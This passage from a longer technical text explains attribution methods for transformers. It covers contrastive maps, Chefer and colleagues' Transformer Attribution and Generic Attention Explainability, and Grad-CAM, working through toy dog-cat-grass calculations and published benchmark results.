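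Their example is "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Plain gradient times input tends to give the highest score to the last word, "from", which requires a verb ending in "-ing". But "crying" and "walking" would fit the grammar just as well. Contrasting "barking" with "crying" highlights "dog", and contrasting it with "walking" highlights "stop".

To test this more widely, they used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, only one of which is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the deciding word is "teenagers", which rules out "herself". Across 12 kinds of sentence pair and two models, contrastive maps generally ranked the deciding word higher than plain maps did, and plain maps did not always beat random scores. The test assumes that the models rely on the same word that the grammar rule does, which seems reasonable but could fail for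 individual sentences.

Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, collecting 4,000 answers.

| Explanation shown | All cases | Cases where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 49.8% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 52.3% |
| Erasing one word at a time | 63.1% | 47.3% |
| Contrastive erasing | 64.6% | 52.3% |

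The contrast helped by only about 1.5 percentage points overall. Even with it, people did little better than chance when the model was wrong.

More recently, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to longer tasks in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*. They studied failures of small language models on tests of instruction following, mathematics, coding and agentic work, using AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, to explain the logit difference between a wrong token and a better one.

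The main difficulty was choosing the pair of tokens. Four language models proposed the first token at which the answer went wrong, and people checked the cases where at least two chose the same token. The rival had to be a likely alternative that put the model back on a correct path when substituted. Tan and colleagues also required a logit gap above 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as probable as the rival. Only 17% to 21% of failures on three of the benchmarks met these conditions, compared with 41% in mathematics. The maps were informative for only some of these failures. Many mistakes apparently do not result from a single choice between two tokens, or at least not one that these strict criteria can identify.

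Attribution methods can also contrast inputs. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) contrasts both outputs and inputs. It measures how far each model component pushes towards the negative answer rather than the positive one, then compares this between two runs, for example on different prompts. *DeltaTrace* (2026) keeps the response fixed and compares the original prompt with one in which some tokens are masked. It divides the change in the response's score among those tokens. This explains what the masked text contributed to the response without requiring the user to name a rival response.

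### How the rival changes the answer

A contrastive map depends as much on the rival class as on the target class. Suppose the dog and cat model had a third class, "wolf", with contributions of (2.6, −1.2, 0). Its logit would then be 1.4, the same as the cat's.

| Explanation | Dog patch | Cat patch | Grass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2.8 | −1.2 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Dog rather than cat | 4.2 | −3.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
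| Dog rather than wolf | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Dog, weighted contrast with both | 2.2 | −1.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The grass is irrelevant to the choice between dog and cat but is the main reason for choosing dog over wolf. The weighted map averages the two comparisons and matches neither. When the map explains a probability, the model's output determines the weights. They therefore change from image to image, and two maps for the same class may reflect different comparisons.

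On real images, the choice of rival often matters less than this. In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) compared a predicted bull mastiff with each of the other 999 ImageNet classes. Their method feeds the gradient of the training loss for the rival class into Grad-CAM. When the model is confident, this comes close to explaining the difference between the two logits. Most of the maps were the same, highlighting the dog's face whether the rival was a golf ball or a minibus. When the rival was the similar-looking boxer, the map highlighted the snout. The choice of rival therefore seems to matter most for classes that are easy to confuse, which is also where people are most likely to want a contrast.

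A contrastive map also hides any evidence that the classes share. If a model recognises both cows and sheep mainly by green pasture, the map for "cow rather than sheep" would leave out the pasture and show only the small details that favoured cow. Someone checking the model might conclude that it relies on the animals themselves, and so would not expect it to fail on a cow standing on a beach.

A positive score in a contrastive map is also ambiguous. The dog patch scores 4.2 for "dog" against "cat" because it raised the "dog" logit by 2.8 and lowered the "cat" logit by 1.4. A patch that left the "dog" logit unchanged and lowered the "cat" logit by 4.2 would get the same score. The two class-specific maps can distinguish these cases, provided that the method gives a correct map for each class.

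## The 2021 method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf, step by step

The quality of a contrastive map depends on the two class-specific maps behind it. Transformer Attribution, the first method of Chefer and colleagues, is meant to produce a correct map for each class without subtracting a rival class's map. The project's documentation, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, divides the method into three phases. First, a modified form of LRP assigns relevance to every entry of every attention matrix. A backward pass then computes the gradient of the target class's score with respect to the same entries. Finally, rollout combines the weighted matrices from all the layers into one map.

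The paper calls a full transformer layer a block and uses "layer" for a single operation inside it, such as one matrix multiplication. It numbers both from the output backwards, so block 1 is nearest the output and block B is nearest the image. Anyone who assumes the usual numbering will multiply the matrices in the wrong order in the last phase.

### The starting relevance and the linear layers

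Relevance starts at 1 on the target class t and 0 on every other class, whatever the size of the logit. Each operation then passes relevance back by the rule

R_j = Σ_i X_j · (∂L_i/∂X_j) · R_i / L_i,

where X_j is one of the operation's inputs, L_i is one of its outputs, and R_i is the relevance already on that output. In a linear layer the derivative is the weight w_ji, which gives the basic LRP rule. The version with a derivative also covers additions and matrix products, which have no weights of their own.

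For linear layers, Chefer and colleagues use the positive-only rule, adapted to the negative values that GELU produces. Suppose a neuron has inputs 2, −0.1 and 1 with weights 1, −3 and −1. The contributions are 2, 0.3 and −1. The paper's rule keeps only the terms with x_j w_ji ≥ 0, so the first input receives 2/2.3, or 87%, of the relevance, the second receives 13%, and the third receives nothing, although it lowered the output by 1. A rule that used only positive inputs and positive weights would give all the relevance to the first input.

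The software library Towhee contains an adapted copy of the original code, which shows how the method treats operations that the paper mentions only briefly. In the layer rules of Towhee (2022), the linear rule leaves out the bias, so the bias receives no relevance. GELU, layer normalisation and softmax pass relevance back unchanged. This is a considerable simplification for softmax, because the code passes each attention weight's relevance only to its own query-key score, even though raising one score also lowers every other weight in the same row.

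### Skip connections and attention

A skip connection adds two sets of activations, u and v. Applied to each in turn, the general rule gives them

R_j^u = u_j / (u_j + v_j) · R_j and R_j^v = v_j / (u_j + v_j) · R_j.

The two shares add up to R_j, so addition conserves relevance (the first part of the paper's Lemma 1). But the individual shares can be very large. The paper's example takes u = (e^a, e^b) and v = (1 − e^a, 1 − e^b), with a relevance of 1 on each output. Both outputs equal 1, so each entry of u and v receives relevance equal to its own value. With a = b = 5, that is about 148.4 for each entry of u and −147.4 for each entry of v. The total is still 2, but small errors in such large numbers can outweigh the other values.

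Matrix products have a different problem, which is that the rule credits each product in full to both of its factors. Within a head, the output for [CLS] is a sum of attention weights times values, o = Σ_j A_j v_j. The rule gives the attention weight A_j a share of A_j v_j / o, and it gives the value v_j the same share. The weights' shares add up to one, and so do the values' shares, so a relevance of 1 on the output becomes a total of 2 on the inputs.

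In the second part of Lemma 1, Chefer and colleagues state only that matrix products do not conserve relevance in general, but their proof shows that the total exactly doubles. (The lemma's equation references are wrong in the preprint but correct in the published version.) Attention contains two such products, queries with keys and attention weights with values. Without a correction, a relevance of 1 entering the attention operation would put 1 on the values, 1 on the queries and 1 on the keys, for a total of 3. Repeating this in every block would make the relevance grow rapidly.

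### The normalisation and its limits

One normalisation step handles both problems. Let S be the total relevance on the output, and let S_u and S_v be the totals that the general rule assigns to the two inputs. Then

R̄_j^u = R_j^u · |S_u| / (|S_u| + |S_v|) · S / S_u,

and the same formula applies to v with the two letters exchanged. The first fraction determines what proportion of the total goes to u, and the second rescales the entries of u to match it. Lemma 2 states two properties. The new totals for u and v add up to S, and each lies between 0 and S. Both follow because the two proportions are never negative and add up to one.

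For a matrix product, S_u and S_v both equal S, so each input gets exactly half of the relevance. The code can therefore skip the formula. A copy of the attention module on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, divides by two after each product. If a relevance of 1 enters the attention operation, the values get 1/2, and the queries and keys get 1/4 each.

In the example with the exponentials, the step replaces 148.4 and −147.4 with about 0.502 and 0.498. The huge values are gone, but so is the minus sign. Since |S_v| / S_v is just the sign of S_v, the formula for v simplifies to

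R̄_j^v = sign(S_v) · S · R_j^v / (|S_u| + |S_v|).

If a branch has a negative total, the normalisation reverses the sign of every entry in it. In the example, v pulled each output down from 148.4 to 1, yet it receives almost as much positive relevance as u. This reversal is how the method achieves the lower bound of 0 in Lemma 2, so the bound is less reassuring than it sounds.

The lemma also bounds only the totals, so large values of opposite sign can remain inside a single branch. Take u = (100, −99) and v = (−99, 100), again with a relevance of 1 on each output. The general rule gives u the shares 100 and −99, and v the shares −99 and 100. Each pair adds up to 1, which is already the correct total, so the normalisation leaves all four numbers unchanged. The lemmas don't address how often this happens in a trained ViT, which is an empirical question.

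### Weighting the relevance by gradients

Every attention matrix now has a relevance R for each of its entries. The backward pass supplies ∇A, the derivative of the target's score y_t with respect to each attention weight. The method combines the two for each block b:

Ā^(b) = I + mean over heads of (∇A^(b) ⊙ R^(b))⁺.

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the superscript ⁺ replaces negative results with zero, a step called clamping. The identity matrix I stands for the skip connection, as in rollout. Without it, a token whose entries were all clamped to zero would disappear from the calculation, an effect called "self inhibition" in the paper.

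The gradient measures how the score would change if one attention weight rose while the others stayed fixed. Softmax makes the weights in a row add up to one, so a weight can't rise alone, but the gradient still shows whether a token's value vector raises or lowers the score.

The formula does not make fully clear whether clamping comes before or after averaging over the heads, but it comes before in the model code of Towhee (2021) and in the Hugging Face copy. If an entry has a product of 2 in one of two heads and −2 in the other, averaging first would give 0, whereas clamping first gives 1. Clamping first therefore avoids cancellation between heads, a fault much like the one Chefer and colleagues found in rollout.

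A practical reason to clamp early comes from *Grad-SAM* (2022), which describes a related method that multiplies attention weights by their gradients. The paper found that most attention weights were close to zero and that many of these had negative gradients. Added together, these small negative products could hide the few large positive ones, so the method sets negative gradients to zero before summing.

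### From attention matrices to a heatmap

The last phase multiplies the blocks' matrices together:

C = Ā^(1) · Ā^(2) · … · Ā^(B).

Because block 1 is nearest the output, this is the same order as in rollout, with the last block on the left. The order matters because the classifier uses only the final [CLS] vector, so in the block nearest the output, only the [CLS] row of each attention matrix can affect the score. The other rows have zero gradient, so the corresponding rows of Ā^(1) are just rows of the identity matrix. In the correct order, a path can run from [CLS] to a patch in the last block, and then from that patch to other patches in an earlier block. In a model with only two blocks, multiplying in the wrong order removes all such paths.

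The rows of these matrices also have different sums, whereas every row in rollout adds up to two before halving. Towhee's code has a line that divides each row by its sum, but it is commented out. Skipping this step only rescales the map in rollout, but here it changes the balance between tokens, because tokens with larger products pass on more.

The identity matrix may dominate the result. In each block, the relevance assigned to the attention weights sums to at most 1/2, and a ViT with 12 heads and 197 tokens spreads it over up to 466,000 entries. Unless the gradients are large, most entries added to the identity will therefore be much smaller than 1. A direct link of 0.03 from [CLS] to a patch then adds 0.03 to the patch's score, while a path through two such links adds only 0.0009. When indirect paths contribute this little, C is close to the identity plus the sum of the blocks' weighted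 matrices. Indirect paths contribute much more in rollout, which gives the identity and the attention equal weight.

The map is the [CLS] row of C, without the entry for [CLS]. For a 224-by-224 image, this leaves 196 scores. A demonstration on Hugging Face arranges them in a 14-by-14 grid, enlarges the grid 16 times in each direction by bilinear interpolation, and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. The method produces only one score per patch, so the smooth outlines in published heatmaps come from the interpolation.

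For text, the scores apply directly to the tokens. Chefer and colleagues show maps for both the positive and the negative class in examples from film reviews, and report that only their method found support for both. BERT splits the word "joyless" into "joy" and "less", and the two pieces supported opposite classes, which makes sense for each piece but is odd as an explanation of the whole word.

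The normalisation keeps the total of the relevance R at 1 in every layer, but the final map does not conserve this total. The method then multiplies R by gradients, discards negative products, adds the identity and multiplies the matrices, and none of these steps preserves a total. A patch's score is therefore not the amount it added to the logit, and the scores need not add up to the logit or to 1.

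### Logits or probabilities

The code differentiates a logit, although the paper describes the model's output y as a vector of class probabilities and takes the gradient of y_t, which suggests a probability. Towhee's model ends with the linear classification layer and returns that layer's output without applying softmax. The visualisation module in Towhee (2022) multiplies this output by a vector with a 1 for the target class and 0 elsewhere, sums the result and computes the gradient of the sum. The same vector supplies the starting relevance. The Hugging Face demonstration confirms that the model outputs logits, because it applies softmax separately when it prints the probabilities.

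The maps are therefore class-specific in intent and not contrastive, with the same advantages and drawbacks as other maps of a logit.

Someone who reimplements the method from the paper's wording alone would get a hybrid in which the gradient of a probability compares the target with the other classes, but the relevance starts from the target alone. In Towhee, the parameter called "index" selects the class, although the documentation of one function describes it as the index of a layer. If the user leaves it out, the code explains the highest-scoring class.

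### The dog, cat and grass example

In the model with a dog, a cat and grass, the correct maps were (2.8, −1.2, 0.6) for "dog" and (−1.4, 2.2, 0.6) for "cat". The model has one attention layer with no skip connection, so the calculation leaves out the identity matrix. Including it would change only the [CLS] entry, which the method discards.

For "dog", head 1 adds 2.6 to the logit and head 2 adds −0.4. The linear rule keeps only the positive term, so head 1 receives all the relevance. Within head 1, the patches contribute 2.8, −0.2 and 0. Dividing by 2.6 gives shares of 1.077, −0.077 and 0. Halving these for the matrix product gives the attention weights relevances of (0.538, −0.038, 0). The gradient of the logit with respect to an attention weight is the patch's value, so the gradients in head 1 are (4, −1, 0).

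| Patch | Relevance, heads 1 and 2 | Gradient, heads 1 and 2 | Product, heads 1 and 2 | Score for dog | True contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.538, 0 | 4, 0 | 2.15, 0 | 1.08 | 2.8 |
| Cat | −0.038, 0 | −1, −2 | 0.038, 0 | 0.02 | −1.2 |
| Grass | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

For "cat", head 1 adds −1.2 and head 2 adds 2.6, so the method drops head 1 instead.

| Patch | Relevance, heads 1 and 2 | Gradient, heads 1 and 2 | Product, heads 1 and 2 | Score for cat | True contribution |
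|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0, 0 | −2, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | −1.4 |
| Cat | 0, 0.385 | 1, 4 | 0, 1.54 | 0.77 | 2.2 |
| Grass | 0, 0.115 | 0, 2 | 0, 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.6 |

Each map gives the highest score to the right animal, which rollout could not do for both classes. The map for "cat" also gets the whole ranking right, but the map for "dog" does not. The grass raised the dog logit by 0.6 but scores 0, because it acted only through the head that the method dropped. The cat patch lowered the dog logit by 1.2 but gets a small positive score.

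The scores for "dog" add up to about 1.10 and those for "cat" to 0.88, while the logits are 2.2 and 1.4. The relevance on the attention weights adds up to exactly 0.5 for both classes, so the difference between the totals comes from the gradients.

Reducing each head's output to a single number exaggerates the rule's effect by making it drop an entire head. In a ViT with 768-number vectors and 12 heads, each head outputs 64 numbers per token, and the rule keeps or drops terms one at a time, so a head that lowers the logit overall would probably keep some of its relevance.

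### When two negatives make a positive

The cat patch got its positive score for "dog" because its relevance and gradient in head 1 were both negative, so their product was positive and the clamp kept it. When this happens, the method counts evidence against a class as evidence for it. In a linear layer, a negative input times a negative weight should count as positive because the product raises the output. But relevance and gradient measure the same effect, so when both are negative, both indicate that the attention weight lowered the score.

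The clamp removes entries whose gradient and relevance have opposite signs. Chefer and colleagues describe the method as iteratively removing negative contributions, but attention weights are never negative, so an entry that lowered the score should have a negative gradient and, if LRP worked perfectly, negative relevance as well. The product of the two would then be positive, and the clamp would keep the entry.

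The error in the example is only 0.02, but it can be much larger. Suppose a single head attends to two patches with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their values for the target class are 1 and −3. The first patch adds 0.8 to the logit and the second subtracts 0.6, leaving 0.2. The attention weights receive relevance of 2 and −1.5, and their gradients are 1 and −3. The products are 2 and 4.5, so the patch that lowered the logit gets more than twice the score of the patch that raised it. This happens because, in this one-number setting, a patch's score is proportional to A_j v_j², and squaring the value removes its sign.

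A more accurate relevance rule makes the problem worse. If the basic LRP rule replaced the positive-only rule in the dog and cat example, the relevance on each attention weight would be its true contribution divided by twice the logit. The final maps would be (1.27, 0.25, 0.14) for "dog" and (0.50, 1.46, 0.21) for "cat". Every score is positive, so the clamp has no effect, and in both maps the wrong animal outranks the grass. The positive-only rule avoided most of this error by removing the head in which it was largest. Clamping the relevance and the gradient separately before multiplying them would remove the error but would not restore the grass's score.

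These calculations cover only one layer. In a deep model, relevance passes through many positive-only layers and normalisation steps before it reaches the earlier blocks, so its sign may no longer match the gradient's. The double negative could then be less common, or other sign errors could replace it, such as the reversed branches at skip connections. Measuring how often each case occurs would be simple, since the code stores both factors for every attention entry.

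The closest published measurement covers sign errors in general. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* evaluated nine methods, including Transformer Attribution. Its test removes the token with the largest absolute score and checks whether the model's confidence changes in the direction the score's sign implies. The results are averaged over three kinds of removal: deleting the token, blocking attention to it and replacing it with a mask. Transformer Attribution's scores are never negative, so the method fails the test whenever removing the top token makes the model more confident.

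Most of the nine methods had this problem. Raw attention and other scores that can't be negative by design did worst, while multiplying attention by its gradient helped a lot. The test would catch the example with values of 1 and −3, because the top patch there lowered the logit. It would miss the error in the dog and cat example, where the top patch is right for both classes and the mistake is further down the ranking. It also does not show whether an error came from a double negative or something else.

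*Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* asks why methods of this kind discard negative values. It traces the practice to Transformer Attribution and suggests that later work adopted it without much examination. Its experiments use the second method of Chefer and colleagues, which multiplies gradients by attention rather than by relevance. In pictures of two animals, that method often gave some positive score to the wrong one. A double negative can't explain this, because attention is never negative. Removing the double negative from Transformer Attribution therefore might not be enough to fix its maps.

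When the paper kept the negative gradients, the wrong animal received negative scores instead. To test this, the paper joined a picture of a zebra to each of 5,000 ImageNet images, explained the original image's class, and removed patches from the lowest score to the highest. The signed maps did clearly better than the clamped ones. They gave the zebra patches the lowest scores, so those patches were removed first, and accuracy on the original class rose at the start. With clamping, a patch that counts against the class can score no lower than an irrelevant one. When the highest-scoring patches were removed first, the two kinds of map did about equally well.

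In images of a single object, however, the signed maps covered only part of the object, and became fuller only after a second object was added. The paper presents this as a failure, but a partial map could be correct if the missing parts did not raise the target's logit.

### Which step separates the classes

The target class enters the calculation twice, through the starting relevance and through the gradient. In the dog and cat example, either one alone would separate the classes. Clamping and averaging the relevance without multiplying by the gradient gives the maps (0.27, 0, 0) for "dog" and (0, 0.19, 0.06) for "cat". Setting all the relevance to 1 and using only the gradients gives (2, 0, 1) for "dog" and (0, 2.5, 1) for "cat". The gradient-only maps rank all three patches correctly for both classes, so including the relevance made the result worse in this example.

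The relevance in this example has passed through only one linear layer. In a 12-block model, it passes through several in each block, and the positive-only rule in those layers tends to average away the differences between classes. In *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, the paper on their second method, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) describe LRP and most of its variants as class-agnostic. If the relevance is nearly the same for every class, only the gradient can make the maps differ between classes.

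*Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* also tried multiplying attention by the absolute value of its gradient. In its example images, the maps no longer distinguished the classes, which suggests that much of the information about the class lies in the gradient's sign. Transformer Attribution preserves that sign only where the relevance is positive. Its class-specificity may therefore depend on the relevance being mostly positive, a property that makes the relevance by itself a poor guide to the class.

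The relevance may also help make the map class-specific. In the block nearest the output, it has passed through only the classification layer, the small network and one more matrix, so it may still differ between classes. Chefer and colleagues found that this block alone gives a map almost as good as the full method. Even so, the gradient probably accounts for most of the difference between classes, especially in the blocks further from the output.

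Chefer and colleagues tested a version with attention in place of the gradient, but only on segmentation and on the predicted class, and neither test shows whether the maps change when the target does. The adapted code allows a more direct comparison. Its "rollout" option clamps the relevance on each attention matrix, averages it over the heads and multiplies the resulting matrices across blocks. This makes it Transformer Attribution without the gradient, rather than a rollout of plain attention. Running it and Transformer Attribution on the same images, for two classes each, would show how much of the difference between the maps comes from the relevance and how much the gradient adds.

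## The simpler second method, for any kind of attention

The second method of Chefer and colleagues helps to separate the two contributions, because it keeps the gradient and leaves out the relevance. Generic Attention Explainability multiplies each attention weight by its own gradient:

Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺.

This formula uses the attention weight A where Transformer Attribution uses the relevance R. The target class therefore affects the formula only through ∇A, the gradient of the target's score y_t. Dropping LRP also makes the method much easier to implement, because LRP needs a backward rule for every operation in the network. This formula needs only the attention matrices and their gradients, which a few lines of code can record as the model runs.

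Chefer and colleagues also wanted a method that covers more models. Transformer Attribution has rules only for self-attention, in which the tokens of one sequence attend to one another. In some models that combine text with images, the words of a question and the regions of a picture also attend to each other.

### Attention times gradient in the dog, cat and grass example

In the model with a dog, a cat and grass, the gradient for an attention weight is the patch's value. Multiplying the weight by its gradient therefore gives exactly what the patch added to the logit through that head.

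| Patch | Products for dog, heads 1 and 2 | Score for dog | Products for cat, heads 1 and 2 | Score for cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2.8, 0 | 1.4 | −1.4, 0 | 0 |
| Cat | −0.2, −1.0 | 0 | 0.2, 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Grass | 0, 0.6 | 0.3 | 0, 0.6 | 0.3 |

Every positive score is half the true contribution, because the method averages the two heads instead of adding them. It avoids both errors made by Transformer Attribution, which gave the grass no credit for "dog" and gave the cat patch a small positive score.

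The remaining error comes from the clamp. The cat patch lowered the dog logit by 1.2 but scores 0, the same as a patch with no effect. Without the clamp, the map for "dog" would be (1.4, −0.6, 0.3), half the correct one. Clamping each head separately, as Transformer Attribution also does, can give a patch a positive score for a class even when the patch's effects in two heads cancel.

In a deep network, the products only estimate the contributions, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes and the later layers are not linear.

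### Rules for two inputs

For a model with text and image inputs, the method keeps four tables of scores. R_tt holds the relevance of each text token to each text token, R_ii does the same for image tokens, R_ti holds the relevance of image tokens to text tokens, and R_it holds the reverse. Before any attention, each token contains only its own information, so R_tt and R_ii start as identity matrices and R_ti and R_it start as zeros.

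The method then goes through the attention layers from first to last and updates the tables. Let q be the input whose tokens a layer updates and k the other input. After self-attention within q,

R_qq ← R_qq + Ā R_qq
R_qk ← R_qk + Ā R_qk.

The first line multiplies R_qq by I + Ā, as rollout does with plain attention. The second line is needed because the tokens of q may already contain information from k, and self-attention passes that on too. When the tokens of q attend to those of k, the rules are

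R_qk ← R_qk + R̄_qqᵀ Ā R̄_kk
R_qq ← R_qq + Ā R_kq.

The last line covers information that started in q, moved into k in an earlier layer and now returns.

The bars on R̄_qq and R̄_kk mark a normalisation. Gradient-weighted values are usually small, so the identity matrix would outweigh everything that self-attention has added to it. To make a token's own content and its context count equally, Chefer and colleagues subtract the identity, divide each row by its sum, and add the identity back. Suppose an image region's row is (1.01, 0.03), where the first entry is the region itself. Subtracting the identity leaves (0.01, 0.03), dividing by 0.04 gives (0.25, 0.75), and the final row is (1.25, 0.75). The other region's share of the row rises from 3% to 37.5%. This step discards the size of the context's effect, so the context gets half the weight even if it hardly mattered to the target class.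 The normalisation also applies only to attention between inputs, so the identity can still dominate in an ordinary ViT.

The transposed matrix on the left of the third rule is harder to justify. Row i of Ā already shows which tokens of k the current token i drew on, so tracing content through the model needs only Ā R̄_kk. The transposed matrix also credits token i with what other tokens drew on, if those tokens had absorbed part of i. The paper explains both outer factors as accounting for context that earlier layers mixed in.

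The row to read depends on the model:

- LXMERT, which answers questions about images, has separate text and image streams that attend to each other. Its [CLS] token belongs to the text, so the [CLS] row of R_tt scores the words and the [CLS] row of R_ti scores the image regions.
- VisualBERT, built for similar tasks, joins words and image regions into one sequence and uses only self-attention. It needs a single table and only the first rule, and the row of the classifying token scores both inputs.
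- DETR, an object detector, has an encoder that processes the image and a decoder whose tokens, called queries, each stand for one possible object. The decoder attends to the encoder but not the reverse, so the fourth rule drops out. Row j of the decoder-to-encoder table is the map for object j.

For models that use only self-attention, the result is a product of matrices I + Ā, as in the last phase of Transformer Attribution. On these models, the two methods differ only in whether they weight the gradients by relevance or by attention.

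### Tests without LRP

Chefer and colleagues tested LXMERT and VisualBERT on 10,000 randomly chosen visual questions from a validation set. They gradually removed tokens from one input, left the other intact, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. Removing the most important tokens first should give a low area, and removing the least important first should give a high one.

| Model and input | Removed first | Generic Attention Explainability | Transformer Attribution | Raw attention | Rollout |
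|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, image | Least important | 63.24 | 61.46 | 61.34 | 58.64 |
| LXMERT, image | Most important | 51.10 | 52.75 | 54.17 | 57.23 |
| LXMERT, text | Least important | 48.70 | 48.24 | 38.32 | 32.05 |
| LXMERT, text | Most important | 21.61 | 21.68 | 32.56 | 39.29 |
| VisualBERT, image | Least important | 68.40 | 68.19 | 67.68 | 67.44 |
| VisualBERT, image | Most important | 49.90 | 49.39 | 50.85 | 58.41 |
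| VisualBERT, text | Least important | 52.79 | 49.68 | 46.99 | 40.93 |
| VisualBERT, text | Most important | 31.66 | 33.91 | 36.52 | 40.77 |

The new method did better in every row but one. Only the LXMERT image rows test the rules for attention between inputs. Transformer Attribution has no such rules, so Chefer and colleagues used the last attention map between text and image instead. To separate the effect of the rules from that of LRP, they also ran the new rules with LRP put back, and the image scores were 62.41 and 51.10. The rules therefore account for the whole gain when the most important regions are removed first, and for about half of it when the least important are removed first. Adding LRP did not improve the results in any of these tests.

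They also tested a ViT on the ImageNet validation images, once with maps for the predicted class and once with maps for the correct class, which they call the target.

| Removed first | Class explained | Generic Attention Explainability | Transformer Attribution | Rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least important (higher is better) | Predicted | 54.61 | 54.16 | 53.10 | 41.52 |
| Least important (higher is better) | Target | 55.67 | 55.04 | – | 42.02 |
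| Most important (lower is better) | Predicted | 17.32 | 17.03 | 20.05 | 34.06 |
| Most important (lower is better) | Target | 16.72 | 16.04 | – | 33.56 |

Each method scores better on one test, by less than a point. Chefer and colleagues conclude that LRP can be removed, and in the supplement they recommend removing it because it is complex to implement. This seems like good practical advice. Relevance may still help find the most important patches of a plain ViT, where Transformer Attribution was slightly better for both classes, but the advantage is small for the work involved.

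Attention is the same for every class, so only the gradient can make the new method's maps differ between classes. Explaining the target class instead of the predicted class still improved the method's scores by 1.06 and 0.60 points, compared with 0.88 and 0.99 for Transformer Attribution. This fits the earlier suspicion that most of Transformer Attribution's class-specificity comes from its gradients.

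### A separate map for each detected object

With DETR, attribution maps can be compared with the outlines of objects. Chefer and colleagues used a DETR model trained only to draw boxes around objects and name them, and turned its attribution maps into segmentation masks for 5,000 images from MSCOCO, a standard detection dataset. For each query with a class probability above 50%, they took the query's row as a heatmap and split it into foreground and background with an automatic threshold. The table gives average precision (AP) and average recall (AR), where higher is better.

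| Method | AP | AP, medium objects | AP, large objects | AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic Attention Explainability | 13.1 | 14.4 | 24.6 | 19.3 |
| Transformer Attribution | 7.2 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 13.4 |
| Raw attention | 5.6 | 9.6 | 6.9 | 11.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Rollout | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

These scores depend on a lenient criterion. A mask normally counts as correct if its overlap with the true outline is at least half of their combined area, but here one fifth was enough. The paper's reasons are that attribution maps often have gaps and that a mask can't be better than the box DETR predicted. With a stricter threshold, the other methods scored only slightly above chance, and the new method scored two to three times the chance level. The paper also leaves out separate results for small objects. The new method clearly beat the others, but its masks were still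 poor, whereas DETR's own boxes had an AP of 51.8.

The other methods were also at a disadvantage because they had to be adapted ad hoc for a decoder. Rollout's version performed far worse than raw attention, although both used the last attention map between decoder and encoder. But rollout also multiplied this map by the accumulated self-attention from both the encoder and the decoder, which probably spread each object's scores over the whole image.

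Raw attention doesn't depend on the class, but it still located some objects because each object has its own query, and so its own row. The experiment shows that the new rules help find the object for a given query. A test of class-specificity would keep the query fixed and ask for an explanation of a second class, for instance why a box labelled "cat" was not labelled "dog".

Chefer and colleagues then removed parts of their method. On DETR, AP fell to 11.7 without the normalisation and to 11.5 when the third rule used Ā alone. Replacing each table at every layer, instead of adding to it, reduced AP to 0.1. On LXMERT, the same replacement gave an area of 41.72 for text whether the most or least important words were removed first, so the maps no longer ranked the words usefully. Without the normalisation, LXMERT's area for images fell from 63.24 to 62.49 when the least important regions were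 removed first, which is worse, and from 51.10 to 50.60 when the most important were removed first, which is better. The paper calls these differences mild and suggests that context matters less for the images because LXMERT receives only 36 preselected regions.

### Grad-CAM on transformers

Grad-CAM did badly in all of these comparisons, even though it uses the class gradient. It comes from convolutional networks, where a layer produces a stack of feature maps A^k, one per channel k, each with a height and a width. Grad-CAM gives each map a weight for class c, the average gradient over its n positions, and adds up the weighted maps:

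α_k = (1/n) Σ_uv ∂y_c/∂A^k_uv, map = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k).

The feature maps are the same for every class, and only the weights change. The method needs one forward and one backward pass and works for any differentiable output. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) note two main weaknesses, which are that the last convolutional layer is coarse and that an average gradient can miss evidence confined to a small area.

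A transformer has no convolutional feature maps, so the method needs a substitute. Wall and colleagues sort the options into two main groups. The first uses the token vectors, dropping [CLS], arranging the patch tokens in their original grid, and treating each entry of the vectors as a channel. The vectors can come from several points in a layer, such as before the attention or after the small network. The second group uses attention, typically with each head as a channel and its [CLS] row as the feature map. Both also require choosing a layer and deciding whether to average the gradients over the patches or take them from [CLS] alone.

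For one standard ViT, these choices give well over 100 plausible maps. Wall and colleagues drew them for a photograph of a terrier. Some highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Maps from the middle layers often looked more plausible than those from the last layer. When the weights came from the patch gradients, the last layer's maps were nearly blank, because the final patch vectors have no effect on the score.

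Of the 175 papers in the audit, 101 cited only the original Grad-CAM or other methods for convolutional networks. Only 26 justified an adaptation to transformers or explicitly built on one, and between them they used 13 adaptations. Authors can therefore pick the most convincing picture, deliberately or not.

For their version of Grad-CAM, Chefer and colleagues used the heads of the last attention layer as channels. The audit calls this a heuristic choice and points out that results against it concern this version, not Grad-CAM in general. In the dog, cat and grass example, the average gradients of the two heads for "dog" are 1 and 0, so the map is the first head's attention, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). For "cat", they are −1/3 and 2, which gives about (0.17, 0.93, 0.57). Each map ranks the right animal first, but the "dog" map ranks the cat patch above the grass because a single weight per head can't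 separate a patch that helped from one that hurt. Generic Attention Explainability avoids this by weighting every attention entry separately.

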